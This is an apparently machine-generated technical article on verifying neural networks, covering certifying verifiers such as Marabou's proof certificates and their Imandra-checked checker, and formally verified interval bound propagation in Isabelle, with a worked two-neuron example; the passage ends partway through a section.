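# Certifying verifiers and formally verified verifiers for neural networks

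## Neural network verification queries and the two routes to a trusted answer

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the field that mathematically proves statements about programs. It aims to prove a statement about every input in some set, usually an infinite one, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network reads five measurements of the aircraft and an intruder, including distance, angles and speeds, and scores five possible pieces of advice. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes one of the properties that the system's engineers formulated, which is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving closer.

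Neural network verifiers, the programs that try to prove such properties, are complicated, and a bug in one can make an unsafe network look safe. Researchers have developed two remedies. One is to have the verifier produce a proof with each answer and check that proof with a small separate program, so that the verifier doesn't have to be trusted. The other is to prove the verification algorithm correct once, before anyone uses it.

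### Networks, queries and answers

Most of this work concerns ReLU networks. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and passes the result z through the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer normally omits the ReLU. The difficulty of verification comes from the kink in each ReLU at zero. Once the sign of every neuron's z is fixed, the network is a linear function of its inputs.

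A query consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and the verifier must determine whether any allowed input produces a forbidden output. SAT (satisfiable) means that such an input exists, and that input is a counterexample to the property. UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that none exists, so the property holds. VNN-COMP, the annual competition of neural network verifiers, uses the same convention. Each of its specifications describes a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that none exists.

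A verifier is sound if it never reports UNSAT when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query of the kind it supports. The two properties are independent, so a program that answers "unknown" to every query is sound even though it settles none of them.

A network small enough to work through by hand makes this concrete. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere in [0,1], and computes:

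- z1 = 2·x1 + x2 and f1 = ReLU(z1)
- z2 = x2 − x1 and f2 = ReLU(z2)
- y = 2·f2 − f1

Query A asks whether y can lie in [4,5]. Query B asks whether y can lie in [1.6,5].

The inputs are never negative, so z1 is never negative and f1 always equals z1. Only z2 can change sign, so there are two cases. If z2 ≤ 0, then f2 = 0 and y = −(2·x1 + x2), which is at most 0. If z2 ≥ 0, then f2 = x2 − x1 and y = 2·(x2 − x1) − (2·x1 + x2) = x2 − 4·x1, which is at most 1. The network reaches that value at x1 = 0, x2 = 1, so the true maximum of y is 1 and both queries are UNSAT.

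Query B is nonetheless harder. A faster argument bounds each neuron separately: f2 is at most 1 and f1 is at least 0, so y is at most 2. This bound is true but loose, because f2 reaches 1 only when x2 = 1, while f1 reaches 0 only when x2 = 0. It rules out query A but does not settle query B. A verifier that used only this method would be sound but incomplete, and would have to answer "unknown" to B. If it could also split on the sign of z2, it would settle both queries. A verifier that can split on every neuron if necessary, and that solves the remaining linear problem in each case exactly, is complete for ReLU networks.

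### Why only one of the two answers is easy to check

Suppose the query is instead whether y can lie in [0.5, 5], and a verifier returns SAT with the input x1 = 0, x2 = 1. Anyone can run the network on this input and get z1 = 1, z2 = 1 and y = 2 − 1 = 1, which is in the forbidden range. This confirms the SAT answer, regardless of how the verifier found the input or whether its code is correct.

Even this check needs some care with rounding. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that met the specification within a small numerical tolerance. But a query that is UNSAT as written can become SAT when its constraints are loosened slightly, so two tools with opposite answers could both count as correct. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the stricter rule now in force. The input must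 satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers rerun the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the resulting output meets the constraints only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the counterexample does not count as proof that another tool's UNSAT answer is wrong. These cases are borderline, and a single run of the network is enough to check the great majority of SAT answers.

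An UNSAT answer comes with no input that can be run through the network to check it. Testing a million inputs and finding only harmless outputs would still leave infinitely many untried. The alternative is to go through every combination of neuron signs, but there are quickly too many to check. The example has one neuron whose sign is in doubt, so it has two cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons, so it has up to 2^300 combinations, a number with 91 digits. Most combinations cannot occur within a given input region, and good verifiers discard huge groups of them at a time, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

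Neural network verification is NP-complete even for simple networks, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out. Solutions are quick to check, but no known algorithm finds them quickly in every case. One of the competition's own benchmarks, SAT ReLU, shows why the problem is hard. Its author, Edoardo Manino, generates random logical formulas whose satisfiability he knows in advance and turns each into a network with a single hidden layer. Half of the network computes whether the formula holds, and the other half detects inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. The formula is satisfiable if and only if some input brings the first output to at least 1 while the second stays at or below 0. A verifier that settled all such queries quickly could therefore also solve Boolean satisfiability quickly.

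If NP differs from coNP, as complexity theorists widely conjecture, then some UNSAT answers therefore have no short proof. However, a proof need not retrace the search that led to it. The two cases above already form a proof for query B, since they split on the sign of z2 and show that y is at most 1 in each case. A reader who knows nothing about verification algorithms can check that the two cases cover every possibility and that the arithmetic in each is correct.

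### How often verifiers err

Two attacks from 2021 showed the weakness of unproved answers. Verifiers commonly reason about real numbers, but deployed networks compute with rounded floating-point numbers. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, Jia and Rinard devised an algorithm that searches for floating-point counterexamples to properties that a verifier has declared safe. Zombori and colleagues built networks with backdoors that any analysis ignoring rounding will miss, so an adversary can design a network to fool such a verifier.

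Verifiers have continued to make ordinary mistakes. In VNN-COMP 2026, a correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150, and eight of the thirteen tools incurred at least one penalty in the main track. Ladner and colleagues list 94 penalties for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT, 2 for SobolBox and one each for CORA and the winner, α,β-CROWN. A newcomer, Agate, had 955, at least partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes its counterexamples. Penalties cover both wrong verdicts and missing counterexamples, so each count is an upper limit on the tool's false UNSAT answers, and probably well above the true number. The best tools also had few penalties; α,β-CROWN, for example, had one and solved 3,164 queries.

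The more serious problem is that the competition can catch a false UNSAT only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce a counterexample, and if no tool does, the UNSAT answer stands. On a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, ACT answered UNSAT to all 200 queries and received full points for each, while α,β-CROWN managed 123 and every other tool fewer. ACT may be good at these networks, and its team says that the tool compares sampled runs with its computed bounds to detect unsoundness. But the benchmark's designers had already filtered out most queries with discoverable counterexamples, and they warn that this version may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether ACT's lead comes from a better method or a bug.

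SobolBox is a clearer case, because its author openly calls its UNSAT answers "high-confidence but unsound". The tool samples inputs, optimises from the most promising ones, and reports UNSAT if the observed outputs stay outside the forbidden set. These answers are unsound because the true range of outputs may be wider than the observed range. Yet SobolBox scored full marks on every query in two benchmarks, so an answer can be correct even when there is no good reason to believe it.

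Benchmarks with known answers, such as SAT ReLU and *SoundnessBench* (2024), help to some extent. SoundnessBench is a set of 26 networks in which the designers planted 206 counterexamples. Many verifiers first run a quick attack, which follows the network's gradients to look for a counterexample, and start the slower proof only if the attack fails. The designers therefore trained the networks to give wrong outputs at the planted points and correct, stable outputs almost everywhere else, so that the attack finds nothing and the verifier has to attempt a proof. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, note that every SoundnessBench query that year was SAT, so an UNSAT answer most likely meant a bug. The 2026 version mixes SAT and UNSAT queries. NeuralSAT incurred eight penalties on it, and α,β-CROWN incurred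 its only one.

Such tests can reveal errors in a verifier but cannot prove that it is correct. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, received no penalties. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it returned 1,947 UNSAT answers in the main track. These answers may well all be right, but the competition did not require proof of any of them. Ladner and colleagues list requiring solvers to produce such proofs as a longer-term goal.

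### Two guarantees

The idea that a program should justify each of its outputs is older than neural network verification. McConnell and colleagues treated it systematically in 2011, calling such programs certifying algorithms. A standard example is a program that decides whether two colours are enough to colour a graph's nodes so that no two neighbours match. If they are, the program outputs the colouring. If not, it outputs a cycle of odd length, which makes such a colouring impossible. In both cases the user can check the evidence instead of trusting the program.

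Proof-carrying code, a term that George Necula introduced in the 1990s, applies the same idea to software from untrusted suppliers. The supplier attaches a proof that the code obeys the recipient's safety rules, and the recipient checks the proof before running the code. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, places certificates for neural networks in this tradition. She also notes that SMT solvers, the general-purpose logic engines from which several neural network verifiers were developed, faced the same problem and solved it the same way.

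A certifying verifier outputs a certificate with each UNSAT answer, and a checker accepts or rejects it. For a ReLU network, the certificate can be a tree of case splits like the one for query B. Each branch ends with a contradiction vector, a list of numbers that the checker uses to confirm that the branch is impossible. According to Komendantskaya, the scheme is worthwhile only if the checker is significantly simpler than the verifier and there are strong guarantees that the checker's code is correct. Without those guarantees, users must still trust an unproven program, though a smaller one.

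Part of her argument for this route is that a mature verifier is a complex library that runs on several platforms, so verifying it directly would be "close to infeasible". That seems right for the tools that win competitions, but the objection is weaker for a new, smaller verifier written with the proof in mind. Verified verifiers are usually of this second kind. A verified verifier is a program whose algorithm or code has a soundness proof checked by a proof assistant or a similar tool.

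The two routes lead to different statements:

- Certifying: if check(query, certificate) accepts, the query is UNSAT.
- Verified: if verify(query) returns UNSAT, the query is UNSAT.

The first guarantee covers the checker but not the solver. Until the checker accepts a certificate for a query, the user has no guarantee about that query, even if the checker has accepted certificates for others. A rejection does not show that the query is SAT. The solver may have reached the right answer but written a faulty certificate, or rounding errors may have invalidated a sound argument. But a bug in the solver, even an undiscovered one, cannot produce an accepted certificate for a false answer. Developers can also rewrite the solver without affecting the guarantee, as long as the certificate format stays the same.

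The second statement covers in advance every run that returns UNSAT, so there is no certificate to store or check. But it does not guarantee that the verifier will reach an answer. A verified program that bounds each neuron separately would prove query A but would not settle query B, even though it is proved sound. Completeness requires a separate proof, and even a complete verifier may take too long to be practical.

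A checker that rejects everything satisfies the first statement, and a verifier that never returns UNSAT satisfies the second, so both routes need experiments to measure how many queries a system settles and how fast. The two routes can also be combined. If a program runs an untrusted solver, passes the certificate to a checker that has been proved correct, and returns UNSAT only when the checker accepts, the whole program also satisfies the second statement, whatever bugs the solver contains.

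## Certifying verifiers: a solver that emits proofs and a small checker

Marabou verifies ReLU networks and other networks built from piecewise-linear functions. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) extended it to write a certificate with each UNSAT answer. They knew of no other neural network verifier that did this at the time. Query B (can the output y of the small example network lie in [1.6, 5]?) is simple enough to follow by hand from the encoding to the checker's verdict.

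### The query as equations and bounds

Marabou represents a query as a list of linear equations, a lower and an upper bound for every variable, and a list of ReLU constraints. Each neuron contributes a variable z for its value before the ReLU and a variable f for its value after it. It also contributes an auxiliary variable a, which stands for the difference f − z. This difference is never negative, because ReLU(z) is never smaller than z. For the example network the equations are:

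1. 2·x1 + x2 − z1 = 0
2. x2 − x1 − z2 = 0
3. 2·f2 − f1 − y = 0
4. f1 − z1 − a1 = 0
5. f2 − z2 − a2 = 0

All five have zero on the right-hand side. If a neuron adds a constant, an extra variable with equal lower and upper bounds can represent the constant.

The query bounds the inputs (x1 and x2 in [0,1]) and the output (y in [1.6, 5]). Propagating the input bounds through the network gives [0,3] for z1, f1 and a1, [−1,1] for z2, [0,1] for f2 and [0,2] for a2. The ReLU constraints are f1 = ReLU(z1) and f2 = ReLU(z2). The checker works on this encoded query, not the network file, so it would not detect a mistake in the encoding.

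### Splitting on z2

Marabou first ignores the ReLU constraints and uses the Simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems, to check whether the equations and bounds have a common solution. If they have none, the query is UNSAT, because adding the ReLU constraints back cannot create a solution. If Simplex finds a solution that also satisfies the ReLU constraints, the query is SAT. Otherwise, Marabou has to split the query into cases.

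Query A, with y in [4,5], needs no split because equation 3 and the bounds on f1 and f2 keep y at or below 2.

For query B the linear part does have a solution. Setting x1 = x2 = 0, f2 = a2 = 1, y = 2 and every other variable to 0 satisfies all five equations and all the bounds. But the real network would give f2 = 0, because z2 is 0. In the linear part, only equation 5 links f2 to z2. Together with the bounds on f2, z2 and a2, it requires f2 to be at least 0, at least z2 and at most 1, which allows values that the real network never produces.

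Marabou splits on the second neuron. In the inactive branch, z2 is at most 0 and f2 equals 0. In the active branch, z2 is at least 0 and a2 equals 0, which means f2 = z2. Marabou then runs simplex on each branch and finds no solution in either, so the answer is UNSAT.

The 2022 certificates added the equation f2 = z2 to the active branch instead of using the auxiliary variable, so the list of equations grew as the search went deeper. With the auxiliary variable, a split changes only bounds, and all leaves share the same equations.

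Larger networks need splits within splits, so the search becomes a tree. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits, and so the proof size, can be exponential in the number of neurons.

### Weights that rule out a leaf

Each leaf of the tree is a linear problem without a solution, and the certificate includes one weight per equation so that this is easy to confirm. The checker multiplies each equation by its weight and adds the results. If the left-hand side of the sum cannot equal zero within the bounds, the equations cannot all hold.

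To state this exactly, let v be the list of all variables, and write the equations as A·v = 0, with one row of the matrix A per equation. Let l and u be the lists of lower and upper bounds. For a list of weights w, let c = wᵀA be the coefficients of the combined equation. The largest value that c·v can take within the bounds is

M(w) = (sum of c_j·u_j over all c_j > 0) + (sum of c_j·l_j over all c_j < 0).

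**Lemma.** If M(w) < 0, then no v satisfies both A·v = 0 and l ≤ v ≤ u.

*Proof.* Suppose some v satisfies A·v = 0 and lies within the bounds. Then c·v = wᵀ(A·v) = 0. But the bounds also imply that c·v is at most M(w), which is negative. This is a contradiction, so no such v exists.

This is one half of a variant of Farkas' lemma, a classical result about systems of linear equations and inequalities. The other half is the converse, that some w with M(w) < 0 exists whenever the linear problem has no solution. The checker doesn't need the converse, because it only evaluates the weights it is given. The solver does, because otherwise some leaves might have no certificate.

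For the inactive leaf of query B, the contradiction vector is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), which selects equation 3 and gives the combination 2·f2 − f1 − y. Since f2 is 0, f1 is at least 0 and y is at least 1.6, its maximum is −1.6.

The active leaf takes all five equations, with weights (−1, 2, 1, 1, −2):

| Equation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −2·x1 − x2 + z1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2·x2 − 2·x1 − 2·z2 |
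| 3 | 1 | 2·f2 − f1 − y |
| 4 | 1 | f1 − z1 − a1 |
| 5 | −2 | −2·f2 + 2·z2 + 2·a2 |
| Sum | | x2 − 4·x1 + 2·a2 − a1 − y |

Giving equation 3 weight 1 determines the other four weights, because no others make f1, f2, z1 and z2 cancel. In the sum, x2 is at most 1, a2 is 0, x1 and a1 are at least 0 and y is at least 1.6, so the maximum is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. This result depends on the split. Before it, a2 could be as large as 2, and the same weights would give a maximum of 3.4, so they would not prove anything.

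The weights don't have to be exact. If rounding in the solver turned the first weight into −0.999, z1 would no longer cancel, leaving −0.001·z1 in the sum. The maximum would rise only to −0.599, so the vector would still be a valid proof. Certificates from a solver that rounds its numbers can pass an exact check, provided rounding raises the maximum by less than its margin below zero.

### How the solver finds the weights

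Simplex solves the equations for some of the variables, the basic ones, in terms of the others. It then keeps exchanging a basic variable for a non-basic one, a step known as a pivot, until all values fit their bounds or one row shows that they never will. In the active leaf it can arrive at the row

y = x2 − 4·x1 + 2·a2 − a1.

With x2 at its upper bound, x1 and a1 at their lower bounds, and a2 fixed at 0, y equals 1. No allowed change to the variables on the right-hand side can raise it to 1.6, so Simplex stops and reports UNSAT. Moving y to the other side gives the sum in the table.

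Pivots only scale rows and add them together, so every row remains a weighted sum of the original equations. To recover the weights without replaying the pivots, Isac and colleagues ensure that each original equation has a variable that occurs in no other. The coefficient of that variable in any later row is then the weight of its equation.

Marabou also tightens bounds as it goes, and it often reaches a contradiction this way. Suppose that in the active leaf it uses one original equation at a time. Equation 3 says that f2 is half of f1 + y, so f2 is at least 0.8. From there the bounds spread through the network and back:

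| Equation used | New bound | Weights that justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | f2 ≥ 0.8 | (0, 0, −½, 0, 0) |
| 5 | z2 ≥ 0.8 | (0, 0, −½, 0, 1) |
| 2 | x2 ≥ 0.8 | (0, −1, −½, 0, 1) |
| 1 | z1 ≥ 0.8 | (1, −1, −½, 0, 1) |
| 4 | f1 ≥ 0.8 | (1, −1, −½, −1, 1) |
| 3 | f2 ≥ 1.2 | (½, −½, −¾, −½, ½) |

The last line contradicts f2 ≤ 1. To get the weights for a new bound, Marabou scales the weights of the bounds it has just used and adds those of the equation that links them. Original bounds need no justification, so their weights are all zero. At the end, Marabou subtracts the weights of the lower bound on f2 from those of the upper bound, which gives (−½, ½, ¾, ½, −½). The maximum of that combination is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so these weights are a second valid certificate for the leaf, quite different from the first.

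A Simplex run can tighten bounds thousands of times, and most of these steps are not used in the final contradiction. To keep the proof small, Marabou stores only two lists of weights per variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound, and overwrites a list when it finds a tighter bound. Each list justifies its bound directly from the original bounds, however many intermediate steps there were. At a split, Marabou treats the new bounds of each branch as original and resets their weights to zero. Weights inherited from higher up in the tree remain valid because a split only tightens bounds. A list of weights cannot justify a tightening that uses a ReLU constraint, so the certificate records those tightenings separately as lemmas.

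### The finished certificate

The certificate for query B is a proof tree with one split, on the second neuron, and two leaves with five numbers each. To check it, a program confirms that the tree belongs to the query and that the two branches are the two cases of a ReLU constraint in the query, and it evaluates M(w) at each leaf.

The checker applies the same few rules to any proof tree, even an enormous one that Marabou produced slowly because of a poor branching heuristic. It doesn't pivot, choose which neuron to split on, backtrack after an unhelpful step or look for tighter bounds. The code for these tasks makes up most of a verifier, and developers tune it constantly. The checker also never divides, which makes its arithmetic more stable, as Isac and colleagues point out.

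Their own checker was nevertheless an ordinary program, which they proposed to treat as trusted code because it was so much simpler than the verifier. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, it is part of Marabou, is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. A user who relies on it has to trust that its code has no bugs and that rounding errors never make a maximum come out negative when it isn't.

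### A checker with a proof of its own

Imandra is both a proof assistant and a programming language (a subset of OCaml). A developer can prove theorems about a program and then run the same code, so the proofs don't rely on a separate mathematical model of the program. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues used Imandra to rewrite and verify Marabou's proof checker over three papers. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) presented the rewritten checker but only began to verify it. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) proved that the leaf check is sound, along with several facts about splits, and left the theorem about whole trees for future work. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2025) proved that theorem.

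In their version, a proof tree is either a leaf, which holds a list of real numbers, or a node, which holds a split and two smaller proof trees. Splits come in two kinds. A ReLU split names the three variables z, f and a of one neuron. A single-variable split names any variable and a number k, and separates the values up to k from the values from k upwards. The checker computes new bounds for each branch:

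| Split | One branch | Other branch |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU split on (z, f, a) | upper bound of z becomes 0; both bounds of f become 0 | lower bound of z becomes 0; both bounds of a become 0 |
| Single variable at k | upper bound becomes k | lower bound becomes k |

The whole algorithm is a short recursion. In outline:

```
check(l, u, tree):
    if tree is a leaf with weights w:
        accept exactly when M(w) < 0 under the bounds l and u
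    if tree is a node with a split and two subtrees:
        reject if the split is a ReLU split on variables
            that no ReLU constraint of the query connects
        compute the bounds of both branches
        accept exactly when check accepts both subtrees
            under their new bounds
```

The checker would be unsound without the test for a legitimate split. A certificate for the example network could then split on z2, f1 and a1, which come from two different neurons. One branch would assume z2 ≤ 0 and f1 = 0, and the other z2 ≥ 0 and a1 = 0. The input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 gives z2 = −1 and f1 = 2, so it belongs to neither branch. The certificate could rule out both branches without considering this input.

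The code replaces old bounds even when they were tighter. If f has a lower bound of 0.25, the inactive branch resets it to 0 and loses an obvious contradiction. Isac and colleagues' example includes such a leaf, and their certificate closes it by identifying the variable whose bounds conflict, whereas a leaf in the Imandra format always needs weights. Replacing the bounds can make the checker reject a valid proof, but it can't make it accept a false one, because looser bounds never exclude a real solution.

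At the leaves, Desmartin and colleagues use a form of Farkas' lemma that suits Imandra's automation. Existing machine-checked proofs of the original form depend on large matrix libraries, so Desmartin and colleagues work with lists of linear polynomials instead. The checker takes the weighted sum and adds suitable multiples of quantities that the bounds make non-negative. In the active leaf of query B, the sum is x2 − 4·x1 + 2·a2 − a1 − y, and the checker adds (1 − x2), 4·x1, 2·(0 − a2), a1 and (y − 1.6). Every variable cancels, leaving −0.6. If a solution existed, the weighted sum would be zero and each added quantity at least zero, so the total could not be negative. The proof of this lemma, including the smaller lemmas it needs, is nearly 200 lines long.

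### Why an accepted tree proves UNSAT

The main theorem states that if the checker accepts a tree for an encoded query, no assignment of values satisfies all of the query's equations, bounds and ReLU constraints. The proof is by induction on the tree.

If the tree is a leaf, acceptance means M(w) < 0, so by the lemma the linear part of the query has no solution. The full query has no solution either, since the ReLU constraints only restrict it further.

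If the tree is a node, the checker has accepted both subtrees. By the induction hypothesis, the query has no solution under the bounds of either branch. Now suppose that some assignment s solves the query under the parent's bounds. The remaining step is to show that s also lies within the bounds of one of the branches. For a single-variable split this is immediate, since every number is at most k or at least k. For a ReLU split there are two cases:

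- If z is negative in s, then f = ReLU(z) = 0. So z is at most 0 and f equals 0, as the inactive branch requires.
- If z is zero or positive, then f = z, and a = f − z = 0. So z is at least 0 and a equals 0, as the active branch requires.

The other bounds, the equations and the ReLU constraints stay the same. So s solves the query in one of the branches, which contradicts the induction hypothesis.

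For query B, a real counterexample would therefore have to lie in the inactive or the active leaf, and the two contradiction vectors rule out both. The argument only requires that the branches together cover every case. They may overlap, as they do at z = 0, and the solver may split on any neuron.

This proof takes half a page on paper but took more work in Imandra, mostly on details that a human reader would skip. The three variables of a ReLU split must be distinct, or one update could overwrite another. The lists of weights, bounds and variables must have matching lengths, and the proof has to show that they still match after every split. Linking the polynomials to the original bounds was also awkward, because one part of the code looks up a bound by its position while another goes through the list from the front. Imandra derived the induction scheme automatically from the checker's recursion,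 and the developers supplied auxiliary lemmas and hints.

The theorem doesn't extend to the ReLU-based lemmas for tightening bounds, so Desmartin and colleagues turned those off in Marabou for their experiments.

### Exact arithmetic

A proof that an algorithm is sound over the real numbers is of limited use if the program rounds its results. In ordinary double precision, 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.1 is about −2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 0. A checker that used this arithmetic and tested only whether the maximum is negative could accept a leaf whose true maximum is zero, even though a maximum of zero is not a contradiction. The Imandra checker uses arbitrary-precision numbers, so it evaluates each leaf without rounding.

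It is unclear how often this matters in practice. In 2023 the developers planned to look for proofs on which the C++ checker fails, for example through numerical instability, while the Imandra checker succeeds. Their 2025 evaluation contains no such case, since both checkers accepted all 456 proofs. The Imandra checker needed about 25 seconds per proof on average, and the C++ checker needed a few hundredths of a second at most. The proofs came from two fairly small networks, and the evaluation left out any proof of 5 megabytes or more, so it is weak evidence about harder cases. The stronger argument for exact arithmetic is that the soundness theorem then applies to the program people actually run.

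### When the checker rejects a certificate

When the checker rejects a proof, the UNSAT answer is unsupported but may still be correct. Suppose a bug flips the sign of the first weight in the active leaf of query B, so the vector becomes (1, 2, 1, 1, −2). The combination is then 3·x2 − 2·z1 + 2·a2 − a1 − y. Its maximum is 1.4, so the checker rejects the tree even though query B is still UNSAT.

Isac and colleagues measured how often this happens. They ran Marabou on 180 queries, four properties for each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, and it returned UNSAT on 113. The proof trees had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, and the C++ checker failed to confirm 77 of them, or about one in 19,000. A single unconfirmed leaf invalidates its tree, so these failures affected 16 of the 113 results. Most of the 16 had only a handful of unconfirmed leaves. One had many more, and the developers suspect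 numerical problems in the query itself, such as equations with very small coefficients.

The checker identifies which leaf has failed, so the rest of the proof need not be discarded. Isac and colleagues propose sending the subproblem at that leaf to an SMT solver, since such solvers typically calculate without rounding errors. SMT solvers perform very poorly on whole neural networks, but by the time the search reaches a leaf, many neurons already have a fixed sign and the remaining problem is much easier. In the developers' experiment, the solver cvc5 showed that all 77 leaves were indeed UNSAT, taking less than 20 seconds for each, so every rejection came from a faulty proof of a correct answer.

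*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that builds on Marabou and writes its proofs in a standard format for SMT solvers. More than 99% of its proofs passed the check. PICID gave an unsound answer on one query, and the proof mechanism identified the steps that might have caused the error.

If the SMT solver instead finds a solution at the leaf that also satisfies the ReLU constraints, that solution is a counterexample to the original query, because branching only adds constraints. The user could check it by running the network on it. If the solver reports UNSAT, the user has to trust the solver for that leaf unless it also produces a proof. Isac and colleagues suggest inserting such a proof into the tree in place of the faulty one. For the Imandra checker, someone would first have to translate the proof into weights and splits, because the checker's proof trees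 can't contain anything else.

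## Formally verified interval bound propagation in Isabelle

Unlike a proof checker, which only checks evidence produced by a solver, a verified verifier must also find the evidence, so its soundness proof must cover the algorithm that finds it. The simplest such algorithm is interval bound propagation (IBP), which makes one pass through the network and computes lower and upper bounds for every neuron from the previous layer's bounds. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes this as enclosing each layer's values in an axis-aligned box. IBP is the fastest and loosest of the common ways to bound a network, according to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026).

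Isabelle is a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if its small kernel can derive it from axioms and inference rules. In Isabelle/HOL, its version for higher-order logic, users write functions much as they would in a functional programming language and then prove theorems about them.

### The rules and why they are sound

An affine layer computes z = W·x + b. Suppose that each input x_j lies between l_j and u_j. To make z_i as small as possible, a positive weight should meet the smallest value of its input and a negative weight the largest. For the upper bound it is the other way round. If W⁺ keeps only the positive entries of W and W⁻ only the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere, the new bounds are

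l′ = W⁺·l + W⁻·u + b

u′ = W⁺·u + W⁻·l + b.

For a ReLU layer, IBP applies ReLU to both endpoints, so [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

**Affine lemma.** If l ≤ x ≤ u in every coordinate, then l′ ≤ W·x + b ≤ u′.

*Proof.* Take one weight w and its input x_j. If w ≥ 0, multiplying l_j ≤ x_j ≤ u_j by w gives w·l_j ≤ w·x_j ≤ w·u_j. If w < 0, the multiplication reverses the inequalities, giving w·u_j ≤ w·x_j ≤ w·l_j. In both cases the lower bound is w's term in l′ and the upper bound is its term in u′. Summing over all inputs and adding b gives the claim.

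**ReLU lemma.** If l ≤ z ≤ u, then max(0, l) ≤ max(0, z) ≤ max(0, u).

*Proof.* ReLU never decreases as its argument grows.

A network is a list of layers. In Isabelle's notation, [] is the empty list and L # Ls is the list with first element L and remainder Ls. Two short recursive functions run the network on an input x and propagate a box X through it. The function `step` applies the affine or the ReLU rule:

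```
run [] x        = x
run (L # Ls) x  = run Ls (L x)

bounds [] X        = X
bounds (L # Ls) X  = bounds Ls (step L X)
```

**Network theorem.** For every list of layers Ls, every box X and every x in X, the output run Ls x lies in bounds Ls X.

*Proof.* We use induction on the list. If it is empty, both functions return their argument unchanged, and x lies in X by assumption. If it is L # Ls, then L x lies in step L X by the lemma for L's type. The induction hypothesis, applied to L x and step L X, then shows that run Ls (L x) lies in bounds Ls (step L X), which is the claim.

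The induction hypothesis has to hold for every input and every box, because the first layer changes both. Nobody would mention this in a proof on paper, but in Isabelle the user has to declare x and X arbitrary. Otherwise the hypothesis covers only the original box and the proof cannot proceed.

A subtler problem is that Isabelle's standard function for combining two lists drops surplus elements without an error when the lists differ in length. If a row of weights were one entry short, `run` and `bounds` would both ignore the last input. The theorem would still hold, but for a different network from the one the user intended. A careful development therefore also checks that the dimensions match.

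Brucker and Stell (2025) reach the same kind of conclusion from two more general properties in *(Extended) Interval Analysis*, an entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP), the main public collection of Isabelle proofs. A function F on intervals is an *interval extension* of an ordinary function f if F([x, x]) = [f(x), f(x)] for every point x. It is *inclusion isotonic* if, whenever an interval Y contains an interval X, F(Y) contains F(X). Together, the two properties imply that F(X) contains f(x) for every x in X, because X contains [x, x], so F(X) contains F([x, x]) = [f(x), f(x)].

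Isotonicity is the property that needs care. Applying f to both endpoints and sorting the results works for ReLU, but for f(x) = x² it gives [1, 1] for the input [−1, 1], which excludes f(0) = 0. This rule is an interval extension of x², since it is right on single points, but it isn't isotonic. Brucker and Stell prove isotonicity for addition, subtraction and multiplication of intervals, and for the composition of functions on lists of intervals. An affine layer uses only additions and multiplications, so these lemmas supply most of what a network proof needs. Brucker and Stell state the enclosure theorem for functions of one real variable, but the same argument works for several.

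### From output bounds to UNSAT

Suppose the allowed inputs of a query form a box X and the forbidden outputs form a box F. The verifier computes bounds Ls X and returns UNSAT if the result and F have no point in common. Because both are boxes, it only has to check whether some output's upper bound is below F's lower limit for that output, or its lower bound is above F's upper limit.

The last step of the soundness proof is by contradiction. If the query had a counterexample x, then x would lie in X and the network's output on x would lie in F. By the network theorem, the output would also lie in bounds Ls X. But the verifier has confirmed that F and bounds Ls X share no point, so no counterexample exists.

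For the example network, the two rules give the neuron bounds that Marabou started from, including [0,3] for f1 and [0,1] for f2. The weight of f1 in y = 2·f2 − f1 is negative, so the lower bound of y is 2·0 − 3 = −3 and the upper bound is 2·1 − 0 = 2. The verifier returns UNSAT for query A, whose forbidden range starts at 4, but can only return "unknown" for query B, whose range starts at 1.6.

Many properties compare two outputs, such as the scores of two classes. The verifier can handle these by adding an affine layer that computes the difference, but it should merge that layer with the network's last layer. Suppose two scores are f and f + 1, with f in [0,10]. If IBP bounds the scores first, it gets [0,10] and [1,11], and subtracting the first from the second gives [−9,11]. If the program subtracts the weights first, f cancels and the difference is exactly 1. Merging the layers requires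 a small extra proof that the new network computes the same differences as the original.

Similar losses occur inside the network, where ReLUs prevent merging. *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* calls this the dependency problem. Interval arithmetic ignores that neurons share inputs, and the error can grow considerably with the number of layers. Changing the network helps only to a limited extent. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that for a certain one-dimensional dataset of three points, there is no ReLU network that interval analysis can prove completely robust.

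### Splitting the input region

A verifier can recover the lost precision by dividing the input region and running IBP on each part. Splitting x2 at 0.5 is enough for query B:

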